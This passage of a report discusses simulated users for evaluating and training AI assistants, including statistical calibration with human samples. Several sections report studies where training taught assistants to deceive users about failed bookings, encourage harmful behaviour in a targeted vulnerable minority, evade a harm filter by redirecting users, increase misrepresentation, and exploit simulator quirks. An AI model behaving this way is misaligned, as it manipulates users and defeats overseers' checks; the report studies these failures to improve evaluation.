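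When the models had to guess participants' initial opinions from their demographics and personality, they put too few people at the extremes, and the final opinions they simulated then differed significantly from the participants' own. Leaving demographics and personality out of the persona had no consistent effect as long as the persona included the initial opinion. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each simulated update moves the user further from any opinion that a real person reported. A simulated patient's attitude to surgery may therefore be realistic at the start but unrealistic by the fourth turn.

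The experiment also included something close to an invariance test. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as one opposing a universal basic income instead of supporting it. The wording made no significant difference to how much people changed their opinions after reading the comments. People's support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points with one wording and 0.36 with the other. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the participants, support fell by 0.54 and 0.05, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 0.50 and 0.13. An evaluator who tested only the models would have reported an effect of wording that people did not show.

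With fewer than 200 people per wording, the study could have missed a small effect on people. The wording did affect people's initial answers on the other two topics, and the models received those answers as part of their personas. The false alarm therefore concerns only how opinions changed after the first answer, which a simulated conversation needs to reproduce accurately.

### A simulator with explicit beliefs

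One way to limit drift is to keep a record of the simulated user's beliefs outside the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built around a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each belief and specifies how beliefs depend on one another. In the paper's example, believing that short videos reduce people's attention span makes a person more likely to believe that social media is making people stupid.

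A language model splits each message from the assistant into claims and records which beliefs each claim supports or undermines, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. The program then raises or lowers the probability of each of those beliefs, giving more weight to the kinds of appeal that sway this simulated person. A language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. For the surgery patient, a reassuring story might raise the probability of "I would recover quickly", which would raise that of "I should have the operation". The patient would start the next turn from those values instead of making up a new attitude.

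Moore and colleagues compared the simulator with people who debated a proposition with GPT-5 and rated their belief after each turn. Of the 171 participants in their main comparison of groups, 32 discussed a set proposition in text, 106 discussed a decision of their own and 24 spoke aloud, which leaves only nine for the control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Among the people whose turn-by-turn ratings the researchers analysed, roughly half barely changed their ratings. The others' ratings changed a lot early on, then went partway back.

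A GPT-5.4 judge rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. The belief-tracking simulator scored 81.3, real people 80.0 and an ordinary prompted model 64.7. These ratings measure what looks human to another model, so they don't show that the simulator's beliefs change as much as people's do. The two simulators differed much less in a test against real outcomes. When they started from the same beliefs as particular people, the average error was 0.143 for the belief tracker and 0.145 for the ordinary model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using another person with similar initial beliefs gave an error of 0.151. Even a very good simulator might not score much better on this measure, since people who start with the same beliefs end up with different ones.

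The clearest difference appeared when the assistant only repeated that the proposition was true or false. Bare repetition moved the ordinary model more than GPT-5's arguments did, by 0.076 on average, but it moved the belief tracker 0.069 less than the arguments did. In one case, it shifted the ordinary model's belief by 0.89, while GPT-5's arguments shifted it by less than 0.01. Repetition therefore ranked second among six persuaders against the ordinary model and last against the belief tracker. Moore and colleagues did not test bare repetition on people, so they assume that people would resist it. That seems safe to assume for a four-turn debate, but perhaps less so for a claim that someone hears every day.

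The belief tracker also depends on what its designers put into it. Some of its simulated people are especially susceptible to authority. But among the 32 people who discussed a set proposition in text, messages that appealed more to authority were associated with less change in the persuader's favour. A larger set of earlier debates showed the same pattern. These are correlations, and the sample of 32 gives only borderline evidence. They fit the earlier finding on Reddit arguments that simulated readers seemed to give too much weight to credibility, which adding an explicit belief state does not correct.

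### What an unrealistic user does to an invariance test

A simulated user who never leaves can make a conclusion shift look either too small or too large. Suppose the survival and mortality versions of the surgery answer differ by 10 points in willingness to have the operation after the assistant's first message. By the fourth message, the assistant has given both figures and explained the period they cover, and the difference has fallen to 2 points. If 60% of real patients leave after the first message, and those who leave would have reacted like those who stay, the average shift is

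0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

A simulation in which every patient stays for all four messages would show a shift of only 2 points. If the influence instead grows from 2 points after the first message to 10 after the fourth, the real shift is 5.2 points and the simulation shows 10. These figures are invented, but *CogManip* also fixes its conversations at four turns.

Dropout can also bias the results from real users. In Huang's data, real users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge than after an endorsement. If the mortality version drives away the most frightened patients, those who finish the conversation will be calmer, and comparing only them will understate that version's effect. The evaluator therefore needs to collect a conclusion from everyone who started the conversation, including those who left after one message.

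Questions cause a different problem because they can change which facts the user receives. A real patient might accept "90 of every 100 patients survive", while a simulated patient might ask how many die, over what period, and whether other treatments exist. The answers supply what the original wording left out, so two versions that would have led people to different conclusions may have the same effect. The simulated patient might also ask more questions after one version than after the other. The groups seeing each version would then have different information, and the evaluation would no longer test presentation alone. The evaluator therefore has to compare the facts in the complete conversations as well as in the opening messages.

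How readily a simulated user objects also matters. An assistant may soften its position when someone argues with it, so a simulated patient who disputes every answer could trigger corrections that most people would never see, and one who never objects would miss the corrections that some people do get.

Skimming, which language models don't do, is harder to study because a transcript of what people typed doesn't show how much they read. An evaluator could give some simulated patients only the opening paragraph of an answer and see whether the shift in their conclusions changes. To decide how many should get only that paragraph, the evaluator would need data on how real people read such answers.

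## Training experiments: assistants tuned to simulated users

Once an evaluator can measure how far an assistant's presentation shifts simulated readers' conclusions, a developer can try to train the assistant to avoid causing that shift. Simulated readers make this practical because training needs reactions to many thousands of answers. But the simulator's errors do more harm in training than in a one-off test, where an error gives the wrong result for one pair of texts. Training adjusts the assistant after every batch of reactions, which pushes it towards answers that the simulator wrongly scores as good.

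Simulator exploitation occurs when an assistant improves in training because of quirks in the simulated user and the improvement doesn't carry over to other users. It can happen without any intention to cheat, as long as the assistant's answers vary and training reinforces the ones that score well.

### How a test becomes a target

Suppose a developer compares each answer with a plain statement of the same facts and penalises the assistant for any simulated shift between them. The assistant's answers differ from the plain statements in only two ways. They can contain an emotional story, such as the one about the retired teacher, and persuasive formatting, such as bold type for the benefits of surgery. In this invented example, each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and shifts are in standard deviations:

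simulated shift = 0.1 × story + 0.6 × formatting

human shift = 0.4 × story + 0.1 × formatting

| Answer contains | Simulated shift | Human shift |
|---|---|---|
| Story and formatting | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Story only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Formatting only | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If an assistant starts with both the formatting and the story, dropping the formatting can cut the simulated shift from 0.7 to 0.1. To the developer, most of the problem seems to be gone, but the human shift falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. Dropping the story instead would have reduced the human shift far more, but the simulated shift would still have been 0.6. It is plausible that a simulator would give the story little weight, since purely emotional replies persuaded simulated forum members less often than real ones.

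Training could even increase the human shift. Suppose the developer also rewards the assistant for satisfying users, and users enjoy moving stories. If the effects of stories add up, an assistant that drops the formatting and tells two stories has a simulated shift of 0.2 and a human shift of 0.8. It scores much better than it did at the start but influences people much more.

A simulator that overreacts to formatting can do a different kind of damage, by discouraging formatting that helps people. Suppose a table of survival and mortality rates for each period helps patients understand the risks without swaying their decision. If simulated readers react to the table, training teaches the assistant to put the figures in a paragraph instead. Patients then understand less, and their judgement is no less biased. Taken to an extreme, this pressure favours answers that say almost nothing, because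 they can hardly change anyone's mind.

A developer can run into these problems without training on the simulated shift, just by repeatedly picking the version of the assistant that scores best. Suppose 20 versions all shift people's conclusions by 0.3, and the simulator's errors vary between versions with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the version the developer picks will show a simulated shift of only about 0.11 on average. It will look far less biased than the others, even though all 20 are equally biased. Adding more simulated readers doesn't remove these errors.

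In these experiments, researchers trained assistants to please simulated users, persuade them or complete tasks for them. They did not train any assistant for presentation invariance, so the risk to that kind of training is inferred from related cases.

### Pleasing a vulnerable minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four environments. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

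The simulated users tended to reward whatever pleased them at the time. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It also left out the negative consequences of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from context and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else appropriately.

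The average shift in conclusions could easily miss an effect limited to a few vulnerable readers. If an answer moves 2% of readers by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all, the average shift is 0.02 standard deviations. By the earlier formula, detecting a shift that small takes about 39,000 people per version. A test that large is feasible with simulated readers, but they would help only if some of them had the relevant vulnerability and reacted as vulnerable people do.

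Two common safeguards worked poorly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the assistant's results on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the assistant look safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking environment the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which a check for false statements would be unlikely to catch. For example, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

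The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to have exploitable preferences. It therefore shows that an assistant can learn through training to find such preferences, even when only a small minority of users have them, but not how common they are among real people. Some of what the assistant learned might well manipulate real users too, rather than only exploit the simulator. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading the people who checked their answers.

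### Winning over a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, checked whether a gain with simulated users carried over to people. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales descriptions for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two texts, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 personas. The model then trained on the text that most personas preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the personas thought of each text.

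Simulated audiences usually preferred the trained models' texts, though by modest margins. Qwen's social media posts gained the most, beating the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Llama's sales descriptions won 55.9% of the time after the second kind of training. When El and Zou showed pairs of these descriptions to people, the people chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

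This result counts against the idea that training on simulated reactions must exploit the simulator. GPT-4o-mini responded to something in the sales texts that also influenced people, and a developer could in principle train an assistant to avoid it. But El and Zou tested people on only one of the three tasks and one of the two models, so the gains in votes and engagement were measured only among simulated voters and users.

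Training also made the texts less honest. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for five kinds of problem, such as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation, and had people check the accuracy of its labels. Across both models and both kinds of training, the rate of these problems rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were both for disinformation in Llama's social media posts. Some of the large relative increases started from a very low base. For example, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

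In the sales descriptions that people judged, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more cases per thousand. That increase is too small to explain a preference of 56% to 44%, so most of the gain must have come from other changes in wording or content. To measure how much came from presentation, an evaluator would have to rewrite the trained model's descriptions in plain language, keep the same claims, and test both versions.

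### Rising reward and falling performance

The clearest sign that agents can exploit simulated users comes from customer-service agents. For *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), researchers mainly at the Chinese company Baidu built thousands of tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a company's database. A program compares the final database with the correct one, so the reward doesn't depend on any model's opinion. But the simulated customer still affects the conversation, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn phrasings that get a particular model to give extra hints.

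To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained two agents based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. They set the customer's temperature to 0.1 for one agent, which made the customer's replies very predictable, and to 1.0 for the other. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward, and sooner. The researchers then tested both agents at several points in training on a separate benchmark, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

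When GPT-4.1 simulated the users, the agent trained at the low temperature improved and then got worse. The decline was sharpest in the retail tasks, where success peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps. The same agent's success did not decline with DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulator used in training, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would not have seen the problem. The agent trained at the higher temperature earned less reward, but its success with GPT-4.1 stayed level or improved, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

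Zeng and colleagues describe the decline as a loss of true competence. The decline is good evidence that the agent had become too specialised in one simulated customer, but GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would have performed with people.

Training for invariance would depend even more on the simulator, because the reward would be the simulated reader's own conclusion instead of a check on a database. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, similarly train assistants on simulated reactions. Before each reply, their simulated user privately evaluates the assistant's last message and rates it from 1 to 5, and the ratings serve as the reward. Naous and colleagues report that this works about as well as using a separate model as judge, with less than half the computation.

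The simulators were trained on real conversations that had no user ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied ratings by inferring what each user thought. In new conversations, the largest simulator's ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.45. Naous and colleagues report that their simulators' ratings agree with real users' ratings better than those of prompted models of the same size do. Even so, an assistant trained this way is optimized for an imperfect copy of one model's guesses about users' satisfaction.

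### What people thought of the trained assistants

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's performance with people. They trained four copies of a small Qwen assistant, each against a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. Two other models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and their average score was the reward.

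All four simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three played a role. One made up the whole conversation, another began with a real user's opening message, and the third received a persona, such as an impatient person who wants quick answers. The fourth had learned to write users' messages from WildChat, an archive of real ChatGPT conversations.

The researchers compared the trained assistants with the untrained one on a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations. Other models checked the answers against a list of requirements. In a separate test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, and chose the better response at each of at least five turns. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

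| Simulated user in training | Benchmark | People |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play with a persona | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training against the basic role-playing user raised the assistant's average score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With people, there was no detectable improvement, although the 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9% doesn't rule out a small one. Participants often praised this assistant's complete drafts and clean structure, but found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. Like the formatting in the invented example, the bullet points may have scored well in training but didn't appeal to people.

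The assistant trained against the simulator built from real messages beat the untrained assistant, and it was chosen over the one trained against a role-playing model 57.3% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model produced no significant gain on the benchmark, but a larger version of the simulator built from real messages raised the result from 68.4% to 75.0%. Human data therefore seems to have mattered more than the simulator's general ability.

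The test with people measured which responses they preferred, not whether presentation changed their conclusions. The simulator used to train the preferred assistant might therefore still react to stories and formatting quite differently from people.

### Better simulators as an answer

Other researchers have tried to prevent exploitation by making simulated users more realistic. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and on people's accounts of why they wrote their messages. They also trained it to reproduce 13 awkward habits of real users, such as keeping a requirement to themselves or gradually changing what they want.

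A test in which different simulators played customers for the same GPT-5.5 agent shows the need for purpose-built simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer. Two small Qwen models with no special training made the tasks too hard, lowering the success rate by about 15 points. With the purpose-built simulators, the rate was within 10.3 points of the human one.

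Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS. They tested both in eight environments, three of which were new to the agents, with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, with a mean of 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the other agent. Adding coaching, in the form of notes on how to improve each answer, raised the mean to 31.09. A model wrote these notes after seeing the simulated user's private thoughts and next message.

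These results suggest the gains were not specific to MIMESIS. But all nine test users were models, and real people took part only in the comparison of simulators, where the agent was fixed. The coaching would also need to be used carefully in invariance training. If a simulated patient's private thoughts about a story differ from a real patient's, the detailed notes would pass that error on to the assistant.

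Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason to care about the simulator's accuracy. They prove a limit on how far an assistant's expected reward with real users can differ from its reward with simulated ones:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) δ_i

Here J is the expected total reward over a conversation, R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn, and H is the number of turns. The simulator's error at turn i, δ_i, is how much its behaviour differs from a real user's. The sum runs from i = 0 to H − 1. If the error is δ at every turn, the sum is δ for a one-turn conversation but 4δ + 3δ + 2δ + δ = 10δ for a four-turn conversation, because an early error can affect the reward at every later turn.

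This is a worst case, since errors can also cancel out. When the reward depends only on the end of the conversation, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows only in proportion to the number of turns. That limit would also apply if an evaluator asked for readers' conclusions once, at the end.

The error δ in the formula is specific to one assistant, because it depends on the conversations that assistant produces. A simulator may therefore closely match people's reactions to the assistant's answers before training but not to the style the assistant develops during training. Suh and colleagues raise this problem and suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

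Wang and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to help users edit documents and solve maths problems. After training with an ordinary prompted simulator, the model's document score, which measures overlap with the intended text, fell from 32.2 to 26.1, and it wrote about 60% more text. Training with a "calibrated" simulator instead raised the score to 34.6. Both simulators improved accuracy on the maths problems, from 82.3% to 89.3% with the prompted simulator and 91.5% with the calibrated one. Training with an unrealistic simulated user can therefore harm performance on one task but not another. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the document score fell, but the prompted simulator may have accepted bad edits too readily, a danger they illustrate with a hypothetical example.

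Their calibration used example conversations from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model playing the user, rather than responses from real people. No people took part in the tests either. The experiment shows that making a small simulator behave more like a large one can improve training. That is weaker evidence than Suh and colleagues' result with human participants.

### Checks that training can't see

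Using varied simulators makes it harder for an assistant to exploit one model's quirks. Results from the LOGIGEN agents suggest that even random variation in the replies can help. But raising the temperature doesn't make a simulator more accurate about what influences people, and combining simulators corrects only the errors they don't share. Suppose the developer in the invented example adds a second simulator that gives the story the same low weight of 0.1 but ignores formatting. The weights then average 0.1 for the story and 0.3 for formatting, so the assistant still has three times as much reason to drop the formatting as to drop the story.

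If the developer can find a simulator that reacts strongly to stories, penalising the largest shift shown by any simulator would work better than penalising the average, because a story that affected only that simulator would still receive the full penalty. This would reduce misses but increase false alarms, and in training each false alarm pushes the assistant to remove something useful.

A developer can also reserve one simulator for testing. In LOGIGEN, tests with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user revealed a decline that did not appear with the training simulator. Suh and colleagues tested with a second simulator, trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants. In these tests, the assistant scored 61.1 without training, 73.0 after training against basic role-play, and 82.8 after training against the simulator built from real messages.

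The held-out simulator correctly identified the best of the three assistants, but it also showed a 12-point improvement from role-play training that people could not detect. Part of the reason may be that the two models that supplied the reward in training also scored this test, so the assistant could have learned to produce responses that those models score highly. The held-out simulator also came from the same base model as the others. Developers should therefore hold out both a judge and a simulator, each with a different origin from those used in training. Even then, a good result with a held-out simulator is only weak evidence that people would benefit, though a poor result is a useful warning.

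The held-out simulator is also no longer an independent test if its results guide development. Someone training the LOGIGEN agent could stop when success with GPT-4.1 peaked. This would probably produce a better agent, but the peak score would overestimate its success rate, for the same reason that the best of 20 simulated shifts looks too good. The final test would need another simulator.

Only people can reveal errors that all the simulators share. In a human audit, the developer gives readers either a sample of the trained assistant's answers or plain equivalents and measures the conclusion shift. The answers have to be collected after training, which may have changed the assistant's style, and should cover the kinds of conversation used in training. In the study by Williams and colleagues, public tests missed the harmful behaviour, probably because they didn't contain the cues that triggered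 it.

The developer must not use the audit's results to train the assistant or to choose between versions of it. Results from people are also the best material for improving a simulator, so the developer needs separate samples for the audit and the simulator, each large enough to detect the smallest shift that matters. Retraining after every failed audit until one succeeds would amount to selecting an assistant for passing the audit. If a biased assistant has a 5% chance of passing an audit by luck, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent audits, even if each audit recruits new readers. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance or make the test stricter with each one.

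An audit should also measure what readers understood. If an assistant has stopped using helpful tables, the audit might find no shift in patients' conclusions, even though they know less about their operation than patients who used the assistant before the training.

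## Using a small human sample to correct simulated results

A developer can use a human sample to correct simulated results as well as to audit them at the end. If the simulator also predicts how each person in the sample will answer, the developer can compare the predictions with the real answers to estimate the simulator's error, then subtract this estimate from the results of a much larger simulated sample. This works even when the simulator is biased, but it reduces the number of human participants needed by less than one might hope, because current models predict individual answers poorly.

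### Validating a simulator or correcting it

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of drawing conclusions about people from simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people in some experiments, then trust it in a related experiment where they have no human answers. An evaluator relies on heuristic validation if they simulate readers of the surgery answer because GPT-4 did well on 70 survey experiments. In statistical calibration, researchers collect human answers in the experiment they want to draw conclusions from and use them to adjust the simulated answers.

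Heuristic validation can't rule out systematic bias, however closely the simulated results match the human ones. Hullman and colleagues draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and others, who require that the model has not trained on any of the experiments the researcher wants to generalise to. This is one of their two conditions for safely replacing human answers with simulated ones. If it isn't met, the model's accuracy on the tested experiments may come from memory. The condition is hard to check because companies rarely publish the training data of their largest models.

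The other condition is that the model's errors don't change the quantity of interest. For a conclusion shift, the average error must be the same for both versions, because even small errors can distort or reverse the shift if they differ between versions. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis that treated them as human labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

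To confirm that the errors are equal, the evaluator would need people's answers to both versions, and with enough of those answers the evaluator would already know the shift.

Hullman and colleagues therefore consider heuristic validation suitable for exploratory work, such as finding a confusing question or deciding which wording to test first. A claim that a presentation does or doesn't change people's conclusions needs human data, alone or combined with simulated answers through calibration. Better prompts and further training can make a simulator more accurate, and so make calibration more precise, but they don't replace calibration.

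### Correcting one average

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra information that may or may not be useful. It combines them using prediction-powered inference, a general method for supplementing a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

Suppose the evaluator has profiles of 10,400 patients. The simulator predicts how every one of them would rate the operation after reading version A. A random 400 of the patients then read version A and give their own ratings. The average gap between their simulated and real ratings estimates the simulator's error, and the evaluator subtracts it from the simulated average for the other 10,000:

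corrected average = F_pool − (F_sample − Y)

Here Y is the average rating that the 400 people gave, F_sample is the average simulated rating for those same people, and F_pool is the average simulated rating for the 10,000 who were not asked. The same formula can also be written as

corrected average = Y + (F_pool − F_sample)

This second form shows more clearly what the simulator contributes. If the 400 patients happen to favor surgery more than the other 10,000, a useful simulator will predict higher ratings for them. The difference between the two simulated averages then corrects for this imbalance in the sample. If the simulator rates everyone 15 points too high, the error cancels out in that difference.

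A poor simulator can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the correction by a weight, λ:

corrected average = Y + λ(F_pool − F_sample)

A weight of 0 gives the human average alone, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The evaluator chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. That weight will be close to 0 if the simulated answers are only weakly correlated with the real ones.

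### Correcting a conclusion shift

To estimate a shift, the evaluator corrects each version separately, using a different random group of people for each, and subtracts:

Δ = [Y_B + λ_B(F_pool,B − F_sample,B)] − [Y_A + λ_A(F_pool,A − F_sample,A)]

In this invented example, 400 people read each version and both weights are 1.

| Average rating | Version A | Version B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 57.5 | −2.5 |
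| Simulated answers for the same people | 75 | 65 | −10 |
| Simulated answers for 10,000 others | 74 | 64.5 | −9.5 |
| Corrected | 59 | 57 | −2 |

The simulation alone gives a shift of −9.5, almost four times the human estimate. The corrected shift stays close to the human estimate because calibration measures the simulator's error on each version against real readers of that version. Calibration can therefore also remove the error that arises when a presentation changes who the model is simulating.

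*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes seven estimators for this kind of analysis, one of which ignores the simulated answers. Three of the others use simulated answers for each profile under both versions, which removes some of the noise from differences between profiles. In the guide's artificial data, where the true effect is 0.3, the seven estimates range from 0.15 to 0.50. All seven confidence intervals contain the true value, but two also contain zero. Evaluators therefore need to choose an estimator before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose whether to report a significant shift.

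### How many people the simulated answers are worth

With n human answers, N further simulated answers and the best weight, calibration multiplies the variance of the estimated average by

1 − r² × N/(N + n)

where r is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated answers for those same people. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this result to plan sample sizes. Dividing n by the factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people who would provide the same precision without a simulator. The table shows it for 400 people and 10,000 further simulated answers.

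| Correlation r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 404 |
| 0.3 | 438 |
| 0.5 | 527 |
| 0.7 | 756 |
| 0.9 | 1,809 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 10,000 simulated patients add as much precision as 38 more real ones. Simulating another million would add only the equivalent of about two more, because the effective sample size can't exceed n/(1 − r²), where n is the number of real patients and r is the correlation. Here that limit is 440. In tests on artificial data, Chen and colleagues found that the gain levelled off once there were about 10 to 20 times as many predictions as human answers.

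Here r measures how well a simulator predicts differences between people who read the same version, whereas the correlations in the archive comparisons measured how well a model predicted average effects across experiments. A simulator that ignored the wording could still help calibration a lot if it predicted which patients were keen on surgery. But even one that got the average shift exactly right would not help if it gave the same rating for every patient who read the same version, so simulated people who are too alike are a problem for calibration too.

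Individual answers are hard to predict. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, models that read a person's whole conversation predicted the change in that person's belief with a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46. At that level, adding simulated answers to a sample of 400 people would give about the precision of 465 to 500 people. Calibration studies have not shown larger gains so far. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones and got at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large social surveys.

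Better models should help only up to a point. Hullman and colleagues note that the same person often answers the same question differently on another occasion, and no simulator can predict that variation from a profile.

Detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations takes 1,570 people per version. Adding a very large number of simulated answers reduces this to about 1,430 if their correlation with human answers is 0.3, and to about 800 if it is 0.7. The saving may still be worthwhile because simulated answers cost so little. Van Loon and Kanopka's guide gives an example with a $5,000 budget, in which human answers cost $5 each and simulated answers cost one cent. The best plan uses 970 people and 7,500 simulated profiles, and its standard error is 28% smaller than 1,000 people alone would give. But the example uses artificial data with built-in correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77, so an evaluator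 should expect a much smaller improvement until a pilot study shows otherwise.

*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no separate pool of profiles. Several models predict how each participant would have answered under each condition, and the method weights their predictions to make the estimate as precise as possible. It also includes a standard statistical prediction from the participants' characteristics, which it relies on if the models' predictions don't help. Across several experiments, cut down to 75 participants each, the method matched the precision of the standard estimate with up to 20% fewer people. The paper's worked example tests whether free-speech framings change Americans' opposition to cancel culture.

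Evaluators should also include the standard prediction, because it makes the comparison fair. Asking patients how they feel about surgery before they read the answer takes little effort, and their responses might predict their later ratings better than a simulator can.

### What has to be true for the correction to work

The people in the sample have to represent the assistant's users. If 400 healthy members of an online panel stand in for patients awaiting surgery, the evaluator learns the simulator's error for panel members and wrongly applies it to patients. The simulated profiles have to represent the same population, so 10,000 personas that a model made up are usable only if they match that population. Weighting can correct some mismatches, but only for characteristics the evaluator has measured.

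The people also have to read the same presentations the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. A correction for the surgery answer can't be relied on for an answer about pensions. If the evaluator wants the average shift across a thousand pairs, people have to read a random sample of those pairs. The correction will then hold for the average but not for any one untested pair.

Every simulated answer has to come from the same model, prompt and settings. If a company updates its model after the evaluator simulates the 400 people but before the evaluator simulates the other 10,000, the difference between the two simulated averages will partly reflect the update. The simulator also must not have learned from the 400 people's answers, for the same reason that audit results must stay out of an assistant's training. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches the sample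 breaks this rule even if no model is trained, and needs new people for the correction.

The choice of weight raises a similar problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected average is unbiased for any weight chosen independently of the human answers, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from those answers. The usual solution is to split the human sample in half and use each half to set the weight for the other.

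Estimating the weight also adds noise, so with a very small sample, using a simulator can make the estimate worse. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), calibration improves the estimate only if the correlation exceeds roughly 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is about 0.05 for 400 people, which most simulators should exceed, but 0.20 for 27 people. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over many samples, so any one sample can still give a misleading correction.

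### Why a non-significant shift is not invariance

Suppose 100 people read each version, and their average ratings differ by 0.05 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.33, so the difference is not significant. This does not show that the presentation makes no difference, because the data are also compatible with a shift of 0.30 standard deviations, and a small enough sample would make almost any effect nonsignificant.

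Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect" and found that almost all relied on a non-significant result.

An experiment can show that a shift is smaller than some margin, but not that it is exactly zero. The evaluator first chooses the margin, say 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the shift is above −0.10 and one of whether it is below 0.10. If both are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the shift lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

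If there is truly no shift, the number of people needed per version for an 80% chance of passing is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,713

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 comes from allowing each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing, or 20% overall. A real but harmless shift of 0.05 makes passing much harder, because it puts the estimate closer to the margin. An 80% chance of passing then requires about 4,950 people per version.

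Calibration can reduce these numbers by the same proportion as before. With enough simulated answers, a sample of 1,713 people can shrink to about 1,560 at a correlation of 0.3 and to about 875 at 0.7.

A shift can also be both statistically significant and within the margin. With 10,000 people per version, an observed shift of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.08. The presentation almost certainly influences readers, but by less than the amount the evaluator considered a concern. How reassuring that is depends on how the evaluator chose the margin.

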